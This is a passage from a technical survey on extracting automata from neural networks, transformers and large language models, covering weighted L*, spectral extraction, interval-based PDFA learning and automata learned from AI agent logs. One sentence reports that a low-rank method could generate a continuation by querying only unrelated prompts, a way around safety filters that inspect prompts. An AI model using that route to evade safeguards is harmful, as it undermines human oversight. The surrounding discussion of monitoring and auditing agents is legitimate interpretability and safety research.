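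### Nearly equal rows

A trained network rarely gives exactly the same probabilities after two different prefixes, so weighted L* treats two rows as equal if their corresponding entries differ by at most a tolerance t.

This creates a problem that ordinary L* does not have. Suppose t = 0.1 and a symbol has probability 0.30, 0.38 and 0.46 after three different prefixes. The first two values differ by 0.08, so they count as equal, as do the last two. But 0.30 and 0.46 differ by 0.16, so they do not. The middle prefix can share a state with either of the others, but all three cannot share one. Equality within t is not transitive, so it does not sort prefixes into classes.

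The algorithm has to choose a grouping, which it does by clustering the rows:

1. Group the rows with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that links rows within t of each other into chains. The three prefixes above would form one group.
2. Split any group whose members lead to different groups on the same symbol, since a deterministic automaton allows only one next state.
3. Split any group that contains two rows more than t apart.
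4. Repeat step 2, because step 3 may have created new conflicts.

The last step splits groups, which never puts distant rows together, so it cannot undo the third step. A solution always exists because, in the worst case, each prefix gets its own state. Each state's distribution is the average of its prefixes' distributions, weighted by the probability of each prefix.

Weiss and colleagues give a small example in which the choice of grouping is arbitrary. The prefixes *aa*, *aaa* and *b* all have the next-symbol distribution (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), but after a further *b*, the probability of an *a* is 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 respectively. With t = 0.1, *aaa* could join either *aa* or *b*, and the algorithm puts it with *aa*. The final PDFA has four states and stays within 0.1 of the target after every string, so the choice did no harm in this case.

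This black-box method therefore has a clustering step, as partition-based methods do, and someone has to choose its threshold. But it clusters the network's answers to queries, so changing the coordinates of the hidden vectors cannot affect the result. The threshold can also be read directly as a difference in probability. And because the table includes longer continuations, the method avoids the main weakness of clustering only the immediate outputs.

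The search for counterexamples draws up to 500 strings from the network and up to 500 from the hypothesis, and compares the two models' next-symbol distributions after every prefix of each string. Drawing from both matters because each can generate strings that are very improbable under the other.

Two further thresholds, usually 0.01, stop the table from following very improbable symbols. Networks seldom learn to give a forbidden symbol a probability of exactly 0, and training does not correct their behaviour after such a symbol. Without these thresholds, L* could spend most of its time adding states for strings that almost never occur. However, they also mean the PDFA does not describe what the network does after a rare symbol, which someone looking for faults might want to know.

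### Small automata and real data

Weiss and colleagues tested the algorithm on two-layer LSTMs. Three of the training languages were designed to be hard to model with n-grams, which are tables that predict the next symbol from the last n − 1 symbols. In two of these languages, the automaton steps through a cycle of states regardless of the symbols it reads, and its position in the cycle determines which symbols are likely. One cycle has nine states and the other has five. The third language's automaton has four states, which track whether the number of 0s and the number of 1s are each even.

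Weighted L* recovered the exact structure of all three automata in 15 to 73 seconds. It did the same for networks trained on probabilistic versions of the seven Tomita languages. On the first three languages, the best n-grams disagreed with the network about the most probable next symbol 12% to 19% of the time. Spectral extraction, the matrix method described below, agreed with the network almost perfectly, but its best results required automata with 44 to 80 states.

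The other networks were trained on data from SPiCe, a competition in next-symbol prediction. The table shows how often each extracted model's most probable next symbol differed from the network's.

| SPiCe task | Weighted L* | Spectral | n-gram | States in the PDFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4% | 5.3% | 9.6% | 4,988 |
| 1 | 9.3% | 31.9% | 33.7% | 152 |
| 2 | 8.0% | 26.3% | 27.8% | 962 |
| 3 | 32.7% | 46.6% | 46.0% | 675 |
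| 4 | 30.1% | 45.3% | 9.9% | 4,999 |
| 6 | 59.3% | 70.5% | 28.5% | 5,000 |
| 7 | 62.6% | 80.1% | 44.1% | 4,996 |
| 9 | 50.3% | 30.3% | 12.3% | 4,992 |
| 10 | 65.1% | 84.5% | 34.8% | 4,987 |
| 14 | 44.2% | 53.1% | 7.9% | 4,999 |

Weighted L* clearly leads on tasks 1 to 3, which are small synthetic languages. N-grams are far ahead on the last six tasks, presumably because the next symbol there depends mostly on the last few. They also used more data, with five million samples.

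The last column suggests another reason. The experimenters limited the algorithm's table to 5,000 prefixes, and on seven tasks the PDFA had almost that many states, so nearly every prefix had its own state. The algorithm had found hardly any repeated behaviour on those tasks, and the PDFA was little more than a list of probable prefixes with their distributions.

The algorithm's lead on task 1 depends on the tolerance, t. It led with t = 0.05 and no thresholds for rare symbols. With t = 0.1, it accepted a PDFA with a single state, which disagreed with the network 37.6% of the time and did worse than both alternatives. Weiss and colleagues recommend starting with a large t and reducing it if the search accepts a hypothesis too soon.

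### A guarantee that survives early stopping

None of the runs in the results table ended with an accepted hypothesis, so it matters how accurate the PDFA is when the algorithm stops early. Weiss and colleagues prove that whenever the algorithm stops, the PDFA's next-symbol probabilities are within t of the network's after every prefix in the algorithm's observation table.

The proof relies on how the algorithm groups prefixes. After reading a prefix from the table, the PDFA is in the state whose group contains that prefix. All the rows in the group are within t of one another, and the state's probabilities are averages over the group, so they are within t of the network's probabilities for that prefix. Each counterexample adds at least one new prefix to the table, so the guarantee then covers more strings.

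The guarantee covers only prefixes in the table. Even for those, small errors in next-symbol probabilities can compound into a large error for a whole string. If the network gives each of 20 symbols a probability of 0.5 and the PDFA gives each 0.6, every step is within a tolerance of 0.1, but the PDFA's probability for the whole sequence is about 38 times the network's. The method is therefore better suited to predicting the next symbol than to estimating the probabilities of long strings.

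### Reading an automaton off a matrix

Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, extract a WFA without comparing states. They object that earlier extraction methods relied on partitioning the hidden states and targeted networks trained to give yes-or-no answers. They mention one exception to the second point, a 2012 extension of Omlin and Giles's method to weighted automata.

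Their method uses a Hankel matrix, which has a row for every prefix and a column for every continuation. Each entry is the value of the string formed by joining its prefix and continuation, so the table of whole-string probabilities above is part of such a matrix. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rows from which scaling and adding can produce all the others. That table has rank 2 because the rows for *b* and *aa* are multiples of the row for ε.

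According to a theorem from the 1970s, a WFA can compute a function on strings exactly when the function's Hankel matrix has finite rank, and the smallest such WFA has as many states as the rank. The rank cannot be larger than the number of states because a WFA with r states holds a vector of r numbers after reading a prefix, and everything it computes from then on is a weighted sum of those numbers. Every row of the matrix is therefore a combination of the same r rows.

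The other half of the theorem provides a method for building the WFA, called spectral extraction:

1. Choose a finite set of prefixes and a finite set of continuations. Ayache and colleagues drew random strings and added all the beginnings of each to the first set and all its endings to the second.
2. Query the network to fill the matrix H for these sets. For each symbol σ, fill another matrix, H_σ, with the values of the strings formed by prefix, σ and continuation.
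3. Choose a number of states r and factor H into P·S, where P has r columns and S has r rows. Singular value decomposition does this by keeping the r strongest components of H and dropping the rest.
4. Compute the WFA's parts from

start = h_row · S⁺, M_σ = P⁺ · H_σ · S⁺, end = P⁺ · h_column.

Here h_row is the row of H for the empty prefix, h_column is the column of H for the empty continuation, and ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, which is used in place of an inverse for matrices that may not have one.

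For the two-state PDFA, the prefixes ε and *a* and the continuations ε and *a* are enough, and the matrices need the values of only eight different strings. The simplest factorisation sets P to the identity matrix and S to H. Each row of M_σ then shows how to build the row for a longer prefix from the rows for ε and *a*. The row for *b* is 0.4 times the row for ε, for example, and the row for *ab* is 0.3 times the row for *a*. The result is

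start = (1, 0), M_a = (0, 1; 0.1, 0), M_b = (0.4, 0; 0, 0.3), end = (0.1, 0.25).

This WFA correctly gives *ab* the value 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, and it assigns the correct value to every other string too. But its weights on *a* are 1 and 0.1, where the PDFA had 0.5 and 0.2, so they are not the probabilities of reading *a* in the two states. Singular value decomposition usually gives a less tidy result, in which each state is a mixture of the original ones.

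This freedom is unavoidable. *Rational Transductors* (2026) restates the known result that the smallest WFA for a function is unique only up to a change of basis (an invertible linear change of coordinates). *SMT-Based Active Learning of Weighted Automata* (2026) also notes that minimal WFAs with different transitions can compute the same function. The coordinates of an extracted WFA's states therefore have no fixed meaning, a defect they share with the coordinates of a network's hidden vectors.

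### Low rank in place of finitely many states

Ordinary L* works if the table has finitely many different rows. Spectral extraction allows infinitely many if they are all linear combinations of a few. The coin-toss example meets this condition because its Hankel matrix has rank 2, even though its next-symbol probabilities never stop changing. The Hankel matrix of any PDFA with n states has rank at most n, so low rank is the weaker assumption.

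A trained network's matrix H will not have exactly low rank, so r sets how much of the network's behaviour to keep. Someone has to choose r, as with t or the number of clusters in k-means. Dropping the weakest components of H gives the rank-r matrix closest to H in total squared error on the chosen strings. This does not bound the error on longer strings, for which the WFA multiplies the same slightly wrong matrices many times.

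Ayache and colleagues tested the method on GRUs trained on 48 synthetic datasets from PAutomaC, a competition in learning probabilistic automata, and on two real ones: English verbs spelled letter by letter and fuel-consumption signals from trucks. They measured quality by perplexity, which compares two models' probabilities for whole strings. The WFA came close to the network on all but two of the synthetic problems. It also scored above 0.8 on about 70% of the problems for ranking the five most probable next symbols, where 1 is perfect. On some problems, a WFA with 25 states was nearly as good as one with 100.

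These results are somewhat optimistic because each score uses the rank, from 1 to 100, and the matrix size that did best on the evaluation strings. The method also needs many queries. With 800 prefixes, 800 continuations and 23 symbols, the matrices have about 15 million entries, although many share a string.

### When the output is not a probability distribution

The formulas don't guarantee that the WFA's values are positive or add up to 1. If the chosen strings capture the full rank and r states can represent the network's function exactly, the WFA's values have both properties because the network's do. Otherwise, some strings can get negative values, which can't be probabilities.

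In the experiments, the WFAs often gave strings negative values. On some PAutomaC problems, the WFA with the best perplexity gave no test strings negative values, but on one problem it gave them to 41% of the strings. The share was above 20% on 14 of the 47 problems listed. For the truck data, it passed 40% at high ranks.

When a string gets a negative value, Ayache and colleagues treat the value as a probability of 0 and replace it with 10⁻³⁰ to compute perplexity. They argue that these strings must be extremely improbable under the network, because the perplexity stayed close to the best possible value and would otherwise have risen sharply. But their perplexity weights each string by its probability, so errors on rare strings hardly affect it. In a language with many possible strings, nearly all of them are rare, and together they can make up most of what the network generates.

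Weiss and colleagues count this as a reason to prefer their method, since a PDFA built by averaging distributions always gives a distribution. For the same reason, they left perplexity out of their comparison and used only scores based on how the models rank next symbols.

In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) apply spectral extraction to a one-layer transformer after rewriting it as a recurrent network. Their matrix covers all strings up to a set length, so its size grows exponentially with that length. They also describe a test that uses only samples to judge whether an unknown distribution is close to that of a WFA, measured by the total difference over all strings. Such a test could catch errors that pass a check of next-symbol probabilities but multiply over a string. But it applies to WFAs that define a probability distribution, which spectral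 extraction does not guarantee.

### Exact algorithms and what they assume

Spectral extraction fixes its strings in advance, so it can miss part of the network's behaviour if none of those strings reveal it. L* can choose strings as it goes, and so can the version for WFAs described earlier. That version looks for linear combinations of rows instead of equal rows, and uses the coefficients as transition weights. *Weighted automata are compact and actively learnable* (Kaznatcheev and Panangaden, 2020) gives an algorithm of this kind whose number of queries is polynomial in the size of the smallest WFA.

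The first hypothesis for the two-state PDFA shows why such an algorithm needs the right counterexamples. It has one state, with a weight of 0.25/0.1 = 2.5 on *a* and 0.04/0.1 = 0.4 on *b*. It is correct for ε, *a* and *b* but gives *aaa* a value of about 1.56, which is too large to be a probability. The string *aa* is also a counterexample, and it leads the algorithm to add the second state.

Pasti, Karagöz and colleagues (2024) keep the automaton deterministic in *An L\* Algorithm for Deterministic Weighted Regular Languages*. They use the values of whole strings but treat two rows as equivalent if one is a constant multiple of the other. In the table for the two-state PDFA, the rows for ε, *b* and *aa* are therefore equivalent, and dividing one row by another gives the transition weights. The algorithm returns the smallest deterministic automaton in time proportional to at most N⁵M²|Σ|²,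 where N is its number of states, M is the length of the longest counterexample and |Σ| is the number of symbols.

This result has strict conditions:

- The answers to membership queries must be exact.
- Something must answer equivalence queries correctly.
- The weights must allow division. They need not allow subtraction, which the methods based on rank require.
- Some deterministic weighted automaton must compute the target function. The coin-toss example fails this condition, so the algorithm would never finish on it.

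A trained network is unlikely to meet all four. Pasti and colleagues describe language models as an ideal setting because the model itself can act as the oracle, but it can answer only the membership queries. They acknowledge that in practice one may have to learn a simplified version of the model. The paper contains no experiments and is useful here mainly for showing what exact learning would require.

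### Replacing the tolerance with an equivalence

*Congruence-Based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) simplifies the network's answers while preserving the logic of L*. It replaces the tolerance with an equivalence relation, so two distributions that are equivalent to a third are always equivalent to each other. One such relation divides the range from 0 to 1 into κ equal intervals and counts two distributions as equivalent if, for every symbol, both probabilities fall in the same interval. With κ = 10, 0.30 and 0.38 fall in the same interval and 0.46 falls in another, so there is no arbitrary choice about how to group them. Other relations count distributions as equivalent if they have the same most probable symbols, or if they give the same symbols a probability above 0.

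Two prefixes u and v then share a state if, for every continuation z, the distributions after uz and vz are equivalent. This is the Myhill–Nerode definition with distributions in place of accept and reject, and most of the theory of L* carries over. The definition divides the prefixes into a unique set of classes. If there are finitely many classes and the equivalence queries are answered correctly, the algorithm stops and returns a PDFA with the fewest states of any equivalent to the network. The exact probabilities in each state can still vary within their intervals.

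A tolerance provides none of this. Carrasco and colleagues give a PDFA with three states, which continue with probability 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. With a tolerance of t = 0.15, there are three ways to group these distributions so that all members of a group are within the tolerance of each other. Two of these groupings lead to an automaton with three states, and the other leads to an automaton with two.

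They also construct a language model for which grouping by tolerance can never finish. Its only symbol is *a*, and the probability of another *a* is 0.4 at certain special lengths and 0.6 at all others. A PDFA with a single state that always gives 0.5 is within 0.15 of this model everywhere. But because the gaps between special lengths keep growing, any two prefixes of different special lengths have some continuation that gives 0.4 after one and 0.6 after the other. These probabilities differ by more than 0.15, so each of the infinitely many prefixes of special length needs its own group.

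An equivalence relation removes this difficulty only in some cases. With κ = 3, the values 0.4 and 0.6 lie in the same interval, so one state is enough. With κ = 10, they lie in different intervals, and the model again needs infinitely many states. The equivalence gives a precise condition for success, which is that the number of classes is finite.

Dividing the range of probabilities into intervals also separates nearly equal values that fall on either side of a boundary. With κ = 10, 0.399 and 0.401 count as different, while 0.30 and 0.39 count as the same. If a network's probabilities vary slightly around 0.4, L* could therefore add states for meaningless differences. Weiss and colleagues had considered using intervals and rejected them partly for this reason. However, equivalent distributions never differ by more than 1/κ, so an automaton learned with κ = 7 also satisfies a tolerance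 of 0.15, though it may have more states than necessary.

The intervals also make the algorithm faster. In *Towards Efficient Active Learning of PDFA*, Mayr, Yovine and colleagues (2022) store what the algorithm has learned in a tree instead of a table. Each internal node holds a continuation, and each branch below it stands for one combination of intervals. To find the state for a new string, the program appends the root's continuation to the string, queries the target, follows the matching branch, and repeats with each node's continuation until it reaches a leaf. This takes one query per level of the tree, whereas a table needs one for every column.

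Mayr and colleagues compared this method with a tolerance-based algorithm on randomly generated PDFAs. On the largest, which had around 300 states, it was about 60 times faster. Both methods matched the targets perfectly on every test score. The comparison does not show how much of the speed comes from the intervals, because the slower algorithm also used a table instead of a tree. The tree lost its advantage when the states had only two different distributions between them, presumably because telling states apart then required queries about longer continuations.

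The targets were known automata, so the program could answer equivalence queries exactly by comparing the target and the learned automaton state by state. The experiments therefore did not test the method on a trained network, where probabilities near the edge of an interval would be a problem and the search for counterexamples could miss errors.

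## Do the two approaches carry over to transformers and large language models?

Query-only methods work on a transformer just as they do on an RNN. Partition-based methods need the network's complete state, but a transformer does not hold this in a fixed-size vector, so researchers must first choose what to partition.

### What counts as a transformer's state

An RNN reads each symbol only once, whereas a transformer that reads from left to right stores vectors for every symbol so far and uses attention to draw on all of them at each new position. Together, these vectors are a complete state, because they determine everything the transformer does next. But their number grows in proportion to the length of the input, so the states do not all lie in one space that a program could divide into regions. In encoder-only transformers such as BERT, a new symbol can also change the vectors for all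 earlier symbols.

The obvious substitute for a recurrent network's hidden state is the last vector the transformer computes before its output. This vector determines the label of the current string, but it may not determine the labels of longer strings that begin with it. Take a transformer that accepts strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. Its last vector only has to encode accept or reject, so the vectors after 0, 1 and 01 could be identical, although these prefixes lead to three different states. No partition of the vectors would then separate those states, but the transformer could still classify longer strings correctly because attention gives it access to the earlier symbols.

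### Training an RNN to imitate the transformer

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, avoid the problem by training an RNN to imitate a BERT-type transformer. They train it to give the same labels as the transformer and to end each string with a hidden vector close to the one the transformer uses to compute its label. The RNN also uses a copy of the transformer's output layer. They then apply the refinement method of Weiss and colleagues to the RNN.

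They tested this on 16 regular languages. For eight of them, the transformer, the RNN and the extracted DFA all agreed perfectly. The table shows some of the other eight. About half the strings belonged to each language, so random guessing would score about 50%.

| Language | Transformer correct | RNN agrees with transformer | DFA agrees with transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 3 | 92.2% | 90.0% | 97.3% |
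| Tomita 5 | 53.1% | 77.9% | 75.7% |
| Tomita 6 | 50.2% | 52.9% | 76.0% |
| Binary numbers divisible by 3 | 47.8% | 65.3% | 69.1% |
| Parity | 50.1% | 49.9% | 99.6% |

The parity figures are puzzling. If the DFA agrees with the transformer on 99.6% of strings and the RNN agrees with it on 49.9%, the DFA and the RNN can agree with each other on at most about half. So the DFA does not accurately describe the RNN it was extracted from, and its high agreement with the transformer cannot be due to successful imitation. One possible explanation is that the transformer and the DFA both accept nearly every string or both reject nearly every string.

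On languages that the transformers learned badly, the DFAs had around 30 states. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the transformers memorise sequences instead of learning the rule. The smallest DFA for divisibility by 3 has only three states. But the RNN agreed with the transformer trained on that language on just 65% of strings, so many of the extra states may describe the RNN's own mistakes. Agreement also depends on which network imitates the transformer. On the fifth Tomita language, it fell from 76% to 68% when a GRU replaced the simple RNN.

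Adriaensen and Maene object that an automaton extracted in this way matches the states of the RNN, not those of the transformer. They also consider the RNN unnecessary, because a transformer that recognizes a regular language must already track the automaton's state in some form. The table supports the first point. The second depends on whether the vector chosen from the transformer encodes the state the transformer tracks, and the parity example above shows that it may not. An RNN at least has a complete state to partition. A compromise would be to send the membership queries to the transformer and use the RNN only to look for counterexamples, which would keep the RNN's mistakes out of the automaton.

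### Partitioning the transformer's last activations

Adriaensen and Maene partition the vectors of activations just before the transformer's output layer. The transformer doesn't compute each vector from the previous one, so getting the vector for a longer string means running the transformer on the whole string. Apart from this, they use the refinement method with the version of L* that learns Moore machines.

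In this study, small transformers with one layer and vectors of 16 numbers were trained to name the target automaton's state after every symbol. This is a favourable case for partitioning because the output layer has to read the state from the last activations, so activations for different states must differ.

The table shows averages over three transformers per language, trained on strings of 32 symbols. The percentages are for the last ten positions of strings of 100 symbols.

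| Language | Transformer correct | Extracted machine agrees with transformer | Target machine recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings that start with 1 (First) | 65.0% | 65.0% | 2 of 3 |
| Strings of 1s only (Ones) | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Position on two squares | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Position on three squares | 95.0% | 95.0% | 3 of 3 |
| Balanced brackets, depth 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 3 of 3 |
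| Balanced brackets, depth 2 | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Parity | 45.8% | 49.6% | 2 of 3 |

For five of the seven languages, extraction returned the target machine every time, usually in about 0.2 seconds. One transformer failed to learn First, and its extraction reached the 30-second limit. The resulting large machine matched the transformer slightly better than the target machine would have, which raised the average length before the first disagreement across the three transformers from 59.3 to 59.7 symbols.

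The transformers trained on parity did not learn it. They made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and near the end of the long strings they did no better than guessing. Yet two of the three extractions returned the exact parity machine within a quarter of a second, presumably because the search had tried only short strings, on which the transformers were still right. Adriaensen and Maene conclude that extraction finds the correct automaton whenever the transformer has learned the language, and their results support this. But extraction can also find the correct automaton when the transformer has not learned the language, as it did for parity.

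Scores for the last ten positions can also miss disagreements earlier in the string. On brackets of depth 2, the transformers were right in all of those positions but made their first mistake after about 45 symbols on average.

Extraction revealed more about transformers trained only on strings from the language. For Ones, the training strings contained no 0s. On the test strings, which included 0s, the transformers got none of the last ten positions right. Extraction took less than 0.1 seconds and produced machines that agreed completely with the transformers. Each was the target machine without its garbage state, the state from which no continuation is accepted. The transformers had learned the allowed strings but not what to do after a forbidden symbol. A common score for such networks counts a string as correctly rejected once the network marks any symbol as invalid, and ignores its later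 predictions. A transformer with no garbage state can therefore get a perfect score.

### A competition with both kinds of network

A black-box method does not require deciding which part of a transformer to partition. *TAYSIR Competition* (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a spring 2023 contest with 11 networks that accept or reject strings and 10 language models, including one transformer in each group. The organisers' example extraction method for the first group applied k-means to an RNN's hidden states, and the results list no score for it on the transformer. Their example for the language models was spectral extraction, which uses only a network's outputs and ran on the transformer as it did on the other models.

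The winners, Muškardin and colleagues, used L* and a related algorithm with guided tests, and applied them unchanged to the transformer acceptor. They extracted a two-state DFA that made no errors on the hidden test strings. Two other teams also made no errors on these strings. One of them, Garat, Iturbide and colleagues, also used active learning and came second overall, according to TAYSIR's *Transformers+RNN* web page.

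Black-box access also helped with some of the RNNs. Five of the ten recurrent acceptors read each string in both directions, so their hidden vectors at any point depend on later symbols as well as the prefix. The winners matched two of these five networks perfectly and a third almost perfectly, while the k-means method was wrong on about half the strings for all three. The k-means method did just as badly on two networks that read in one direction, so the direction of reading cannot be the whole explanation. The organisers had also removed the networks that their example methods handled perfectly, which makes those methods look worse than they are.

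The transformer language model was harder. It had eight layers and an alphabet of 33 symbols, and it was trained on natural-language data. To get a finite set of labels, Muškardin and colleagues sorted the network's outputs on known strings, divided them into 20 groups of equal size, and used each group's average as a label. The method ran without trouble, but it produced a Moore machine with 1,412 states, more than for any other language model in the competition and too many to explain much. The machine's squared error was 28% lower than that of spectral extraction, the smallest improvement in the ten tasks.

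### Why large language models are harder to query

Both TAYSIR transformers had small alphabets. A large language model's alphabet is its set of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and there may be 100,000 of them. The L* table grows with the alphabet, so even an automaton with ten states would require about a million rows.

The answers may also be incomplete. Some interfaces return probabilities only for the few most likely tokens, and others return only text. A user can estimate a missing probability by sampling repeatedly, but if the probability is near 0.5, a single table entry requires about 2,500 samples to reduce the standard error to 0.01. The estimates also vary between attempts, which violates the assumption that the same string always gets the same answer. Small numerical differences between runs can have the same effect even without sampling.

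The time and money needed for queries are another limit. The property-directed checks on LSTMs described earlier used about 28,000 queries on average, and full extraction used 3.7 million. At a tenth of a second per query, the checks would take about 47 minutes and full extraction more than four days. Running queries in parallel would shorten these times but wouldn't reduce the total price.

It is also unclear which strings to test. Random sequences of tokens are gibberish, and a guarantee about them says little about ordinary use.

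### Asking a narrower question

One response is to extract an automaton for a small part of the model's behaviour. *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) combines a language model with a guide, an automaton that lists which symbols may come next. The learner uses the guide's small alphabet instead of the model's vocabulary. If a symbol corresponds to several tokens, its probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities. The learned PDFA describes the model as constrained by the guide.

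Constraints create probabilities of exactly 0, so generation may never end. In one example, a state stops with probability 0.2, and the other two symbols are more likely. Keeping only the two most likely symbols removes the option to stop, and 70% of the strings then go on forever. The zeros also make an ordinary learner waste queries on what follows strings that the constrained model can never produce.

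Carrasco and colleagues therefore change the test for whether two prefixes u and v share a state. Either both must be impossible, or both must be possible and meet this condition:

for every continuation z such that uz and vz are both possible, the distributions after uz and vz are equivalent.

Equivalent distributions must also give probability 0 to the same symbols. The Omit-Zero algorithm never queries strings with probability 0. On random PDFAs with about 1,000 states, in which most probabilities were 0, it was about 24 times as fast as a version that didn't avoid such strings.

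They applied it to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. In one test, the guide allowed "The man was trained in" or "The woman was trained in", followed by one of ten fields. They kept the two most likely symbols at each step.

| Start of sentence | Each word begins with a space | No added spaces |
|---|---|---|
| The man was trained in | medicine 0.57, engineering 0.43 | art 0.72, math 0.28 |
| The woman was trained in | medicine 0.65, business 0.35 | art 0.80, engineering 0.20 |

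Engineering appears only for the man in one version and only for the woman in the other because the software divides the text into tokens differently. *Medicine* is a single token when a space precedes it, but without the space it becomes *med*, *ic* and *ine*, and its probability is a product of three numbers. The words also appear to run together in the version without the space, which makes it the less natural test. Anyone who uses an extracted automaton to study bias has to check that the result does not depend on such choices.

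They also had GPT-2 generate numbers between 0 and 1, one digit at a time, and drew 10,000 numbers from the model and 10,000 from the PDFA. Statistical tests found no difference between the two sets. When they allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens, the PDFA was less accurate, even though they raised the time limit from 30 to 300 seconds. Its numbers still matched GPT-2's when sorted into ten intervals, but not when sorted into 20.

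### Low rank in place of states

Another approach keeps the full vocabulary but doesn't look for a small set of states. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) studies a matrix similar to the Hankel matrix used in spectral extraction. Each row stands for a prefix, and each column for a continuation followed by one more token. The entry is that token's logit, defined as its log probability minus the average log probability over all tokens.

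If this matrix has rank d, a simple machine can reproduce the model exactly. The machine holds a vector x of d numbers, multiplies it by a matrix for each token it reads, and computes the next-token probabilities as

softmax(Bx),

where B is another matrix and softmax turns logits into probabilities. This is close to a weighted automaton. The difference is that the linear part produces logits, so the final probabilities are always positive and add up to 1, which the values of a weighted automaton may not.

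With 10,000 prefixes, 10,000 continuations and 100,000 tokens, the matrix would have 10¹³ entries, so Golowich and colleagues kept only the 50 most likely tokens for each continuation. Low-rank matrices gave good approximations for a range of open models, and the quality of the approximation hardly changed with sample size. The low-rank structure was absent at the start of training but appeared early on.

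They also used it to generate text. They expressed the row for one prompt as a combination of rows for unrelated prompts, some of them nonsense, and then produced a coherent continuation by querying the model only on those other prompts. They point out that this could get around safety filters that inspect prompts.

A follow-up paper turns the idea into a learning algorithm. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, first show why queries are necessary. Even models of rank 2 can encode a problem that researchers widely believe no efficient algorithm can solve from samples alone. With queries, the algorithm works as follows:

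1. For each position in the string, choose some prefixes as a basis and a set of continuations, and query the logits for every combination.
2. To predict the next token after a new string, express its row as a combination of the basis rows. The algorithm solves for all positions at once and keeps each coefficient between −2 and 2, because errors can grow exponentially if it works one step at a time.
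3. Draw strings from the model and compare the predicted logits with the real ones on sampled continuations.
4. If a continuation exposes an error, add it to the set and start again.

As in L*, a counterexample adds a column. The number of columns added at each position is roughly proportional to d, since each must add a direction that the earlier columns lack. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, and the learned distribution over whole strings is close to the model's if the low-rank approximation is accurate enough.

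The proof needs the approximation error to fall as a high inverse power of the rank d, but Golowich and colleagues found that it fell only as d^(−0.1) on a one-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo. At that rate, halving the error requires a rank 1,024 times as large. They acknowledge this gap but still consider low rank a more realistic assumption than those used in earlier theory.

They ran a simplified version on a small model trained on children's stories. With rank 4,000, it produced readable but clumsy text, such as "One day was a little girl". A machine that holds 4,000 numbers imitates the model with less computation, but a person cannot read it as an explanation. The algorithm also needs logits for the full vocabulary, so it cannot run on an interface that returns only text.

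### Automata from the logs of AI agents

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, August 2026) builds automata for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools. The method uses logs of past runs and no queries. It reduces each step to a symbol such as *search* or *edit* and builds a tree of all the recorded sequences. It then merges all the tree's states that the same action leads to, so each state represents only the last action. Finally, it drops transitions that occur only once in the logs, unless a state has no other transition.

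On twelve public datasets, the automata had between 7 and 43 states, one for each kind of action plus a start state. They could follow at least 99.7% of the steps in new runs and rejected at least 99.9% of runs with shuffled steps. Their small size follows from how states are defined, so it isn't evidence that the agents are simple. The automata predict the next action about as well as a table of which action tends to follow which.

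Such an automaton cannot express a rule that depends on earlier steps. Suppose an agent must get a customer's confirmation before it issues a refund, and it often looks up the order in between. After the lookup, the automaton is in the same state whether or not the customer has confirmed, so if it allows a refund when the customer has confirmed, it also allows one when the customer hasn't.

The automata were more useful as a source of statistics. Whether an automaton could follow a run barely predicted whether the run succeeded. Features such as how often a run visited each state and how unusual its transitions were predicted success better. On the dataset where they worked best, they ranked a failed run above a successful one 94% of the time. A simple monitor for a coding agent scored 0.904 on F1, a measure that combines missed failures and false alarms. But 84% of those runs failed, so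 flagging every run would have scored higher, at 0.914.

Cho and colleagues also argue that an agent's tools and instructions shape its behaviour more than the choice of language model. The better evidence for this is that automata built separately for four models shared 80% to 92% of their main transitions. They also note that one automaton built from the logs of all four models could follow the runs of each, but this is weak support because merging keeps every transition in the logs and the last step removes only those that occur once.

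The larger limitation is that logs contain only what the agents did. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they recover the observed behaviour, not the process that generated it. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that recovering the process from positive examples alone is impossible in general. Cho and colleagues do give a guarantee for common behaviour. For a coding agent with 51 transitions, 693 independent runs are enough to observe, with 95% probability, every transition that occurs in at least 1% of runs. For transitions that occur in one run in 10,000, the same formula gives about 69,000 runs, and the method would still delete any that appeared only once. A safety auditor may be looking for these rare actions. L* could be used to query what the agent does after an unusual sequence of steps, but someone would have to recreate that situation, probably in a simulator, and run the agent in it several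 times.
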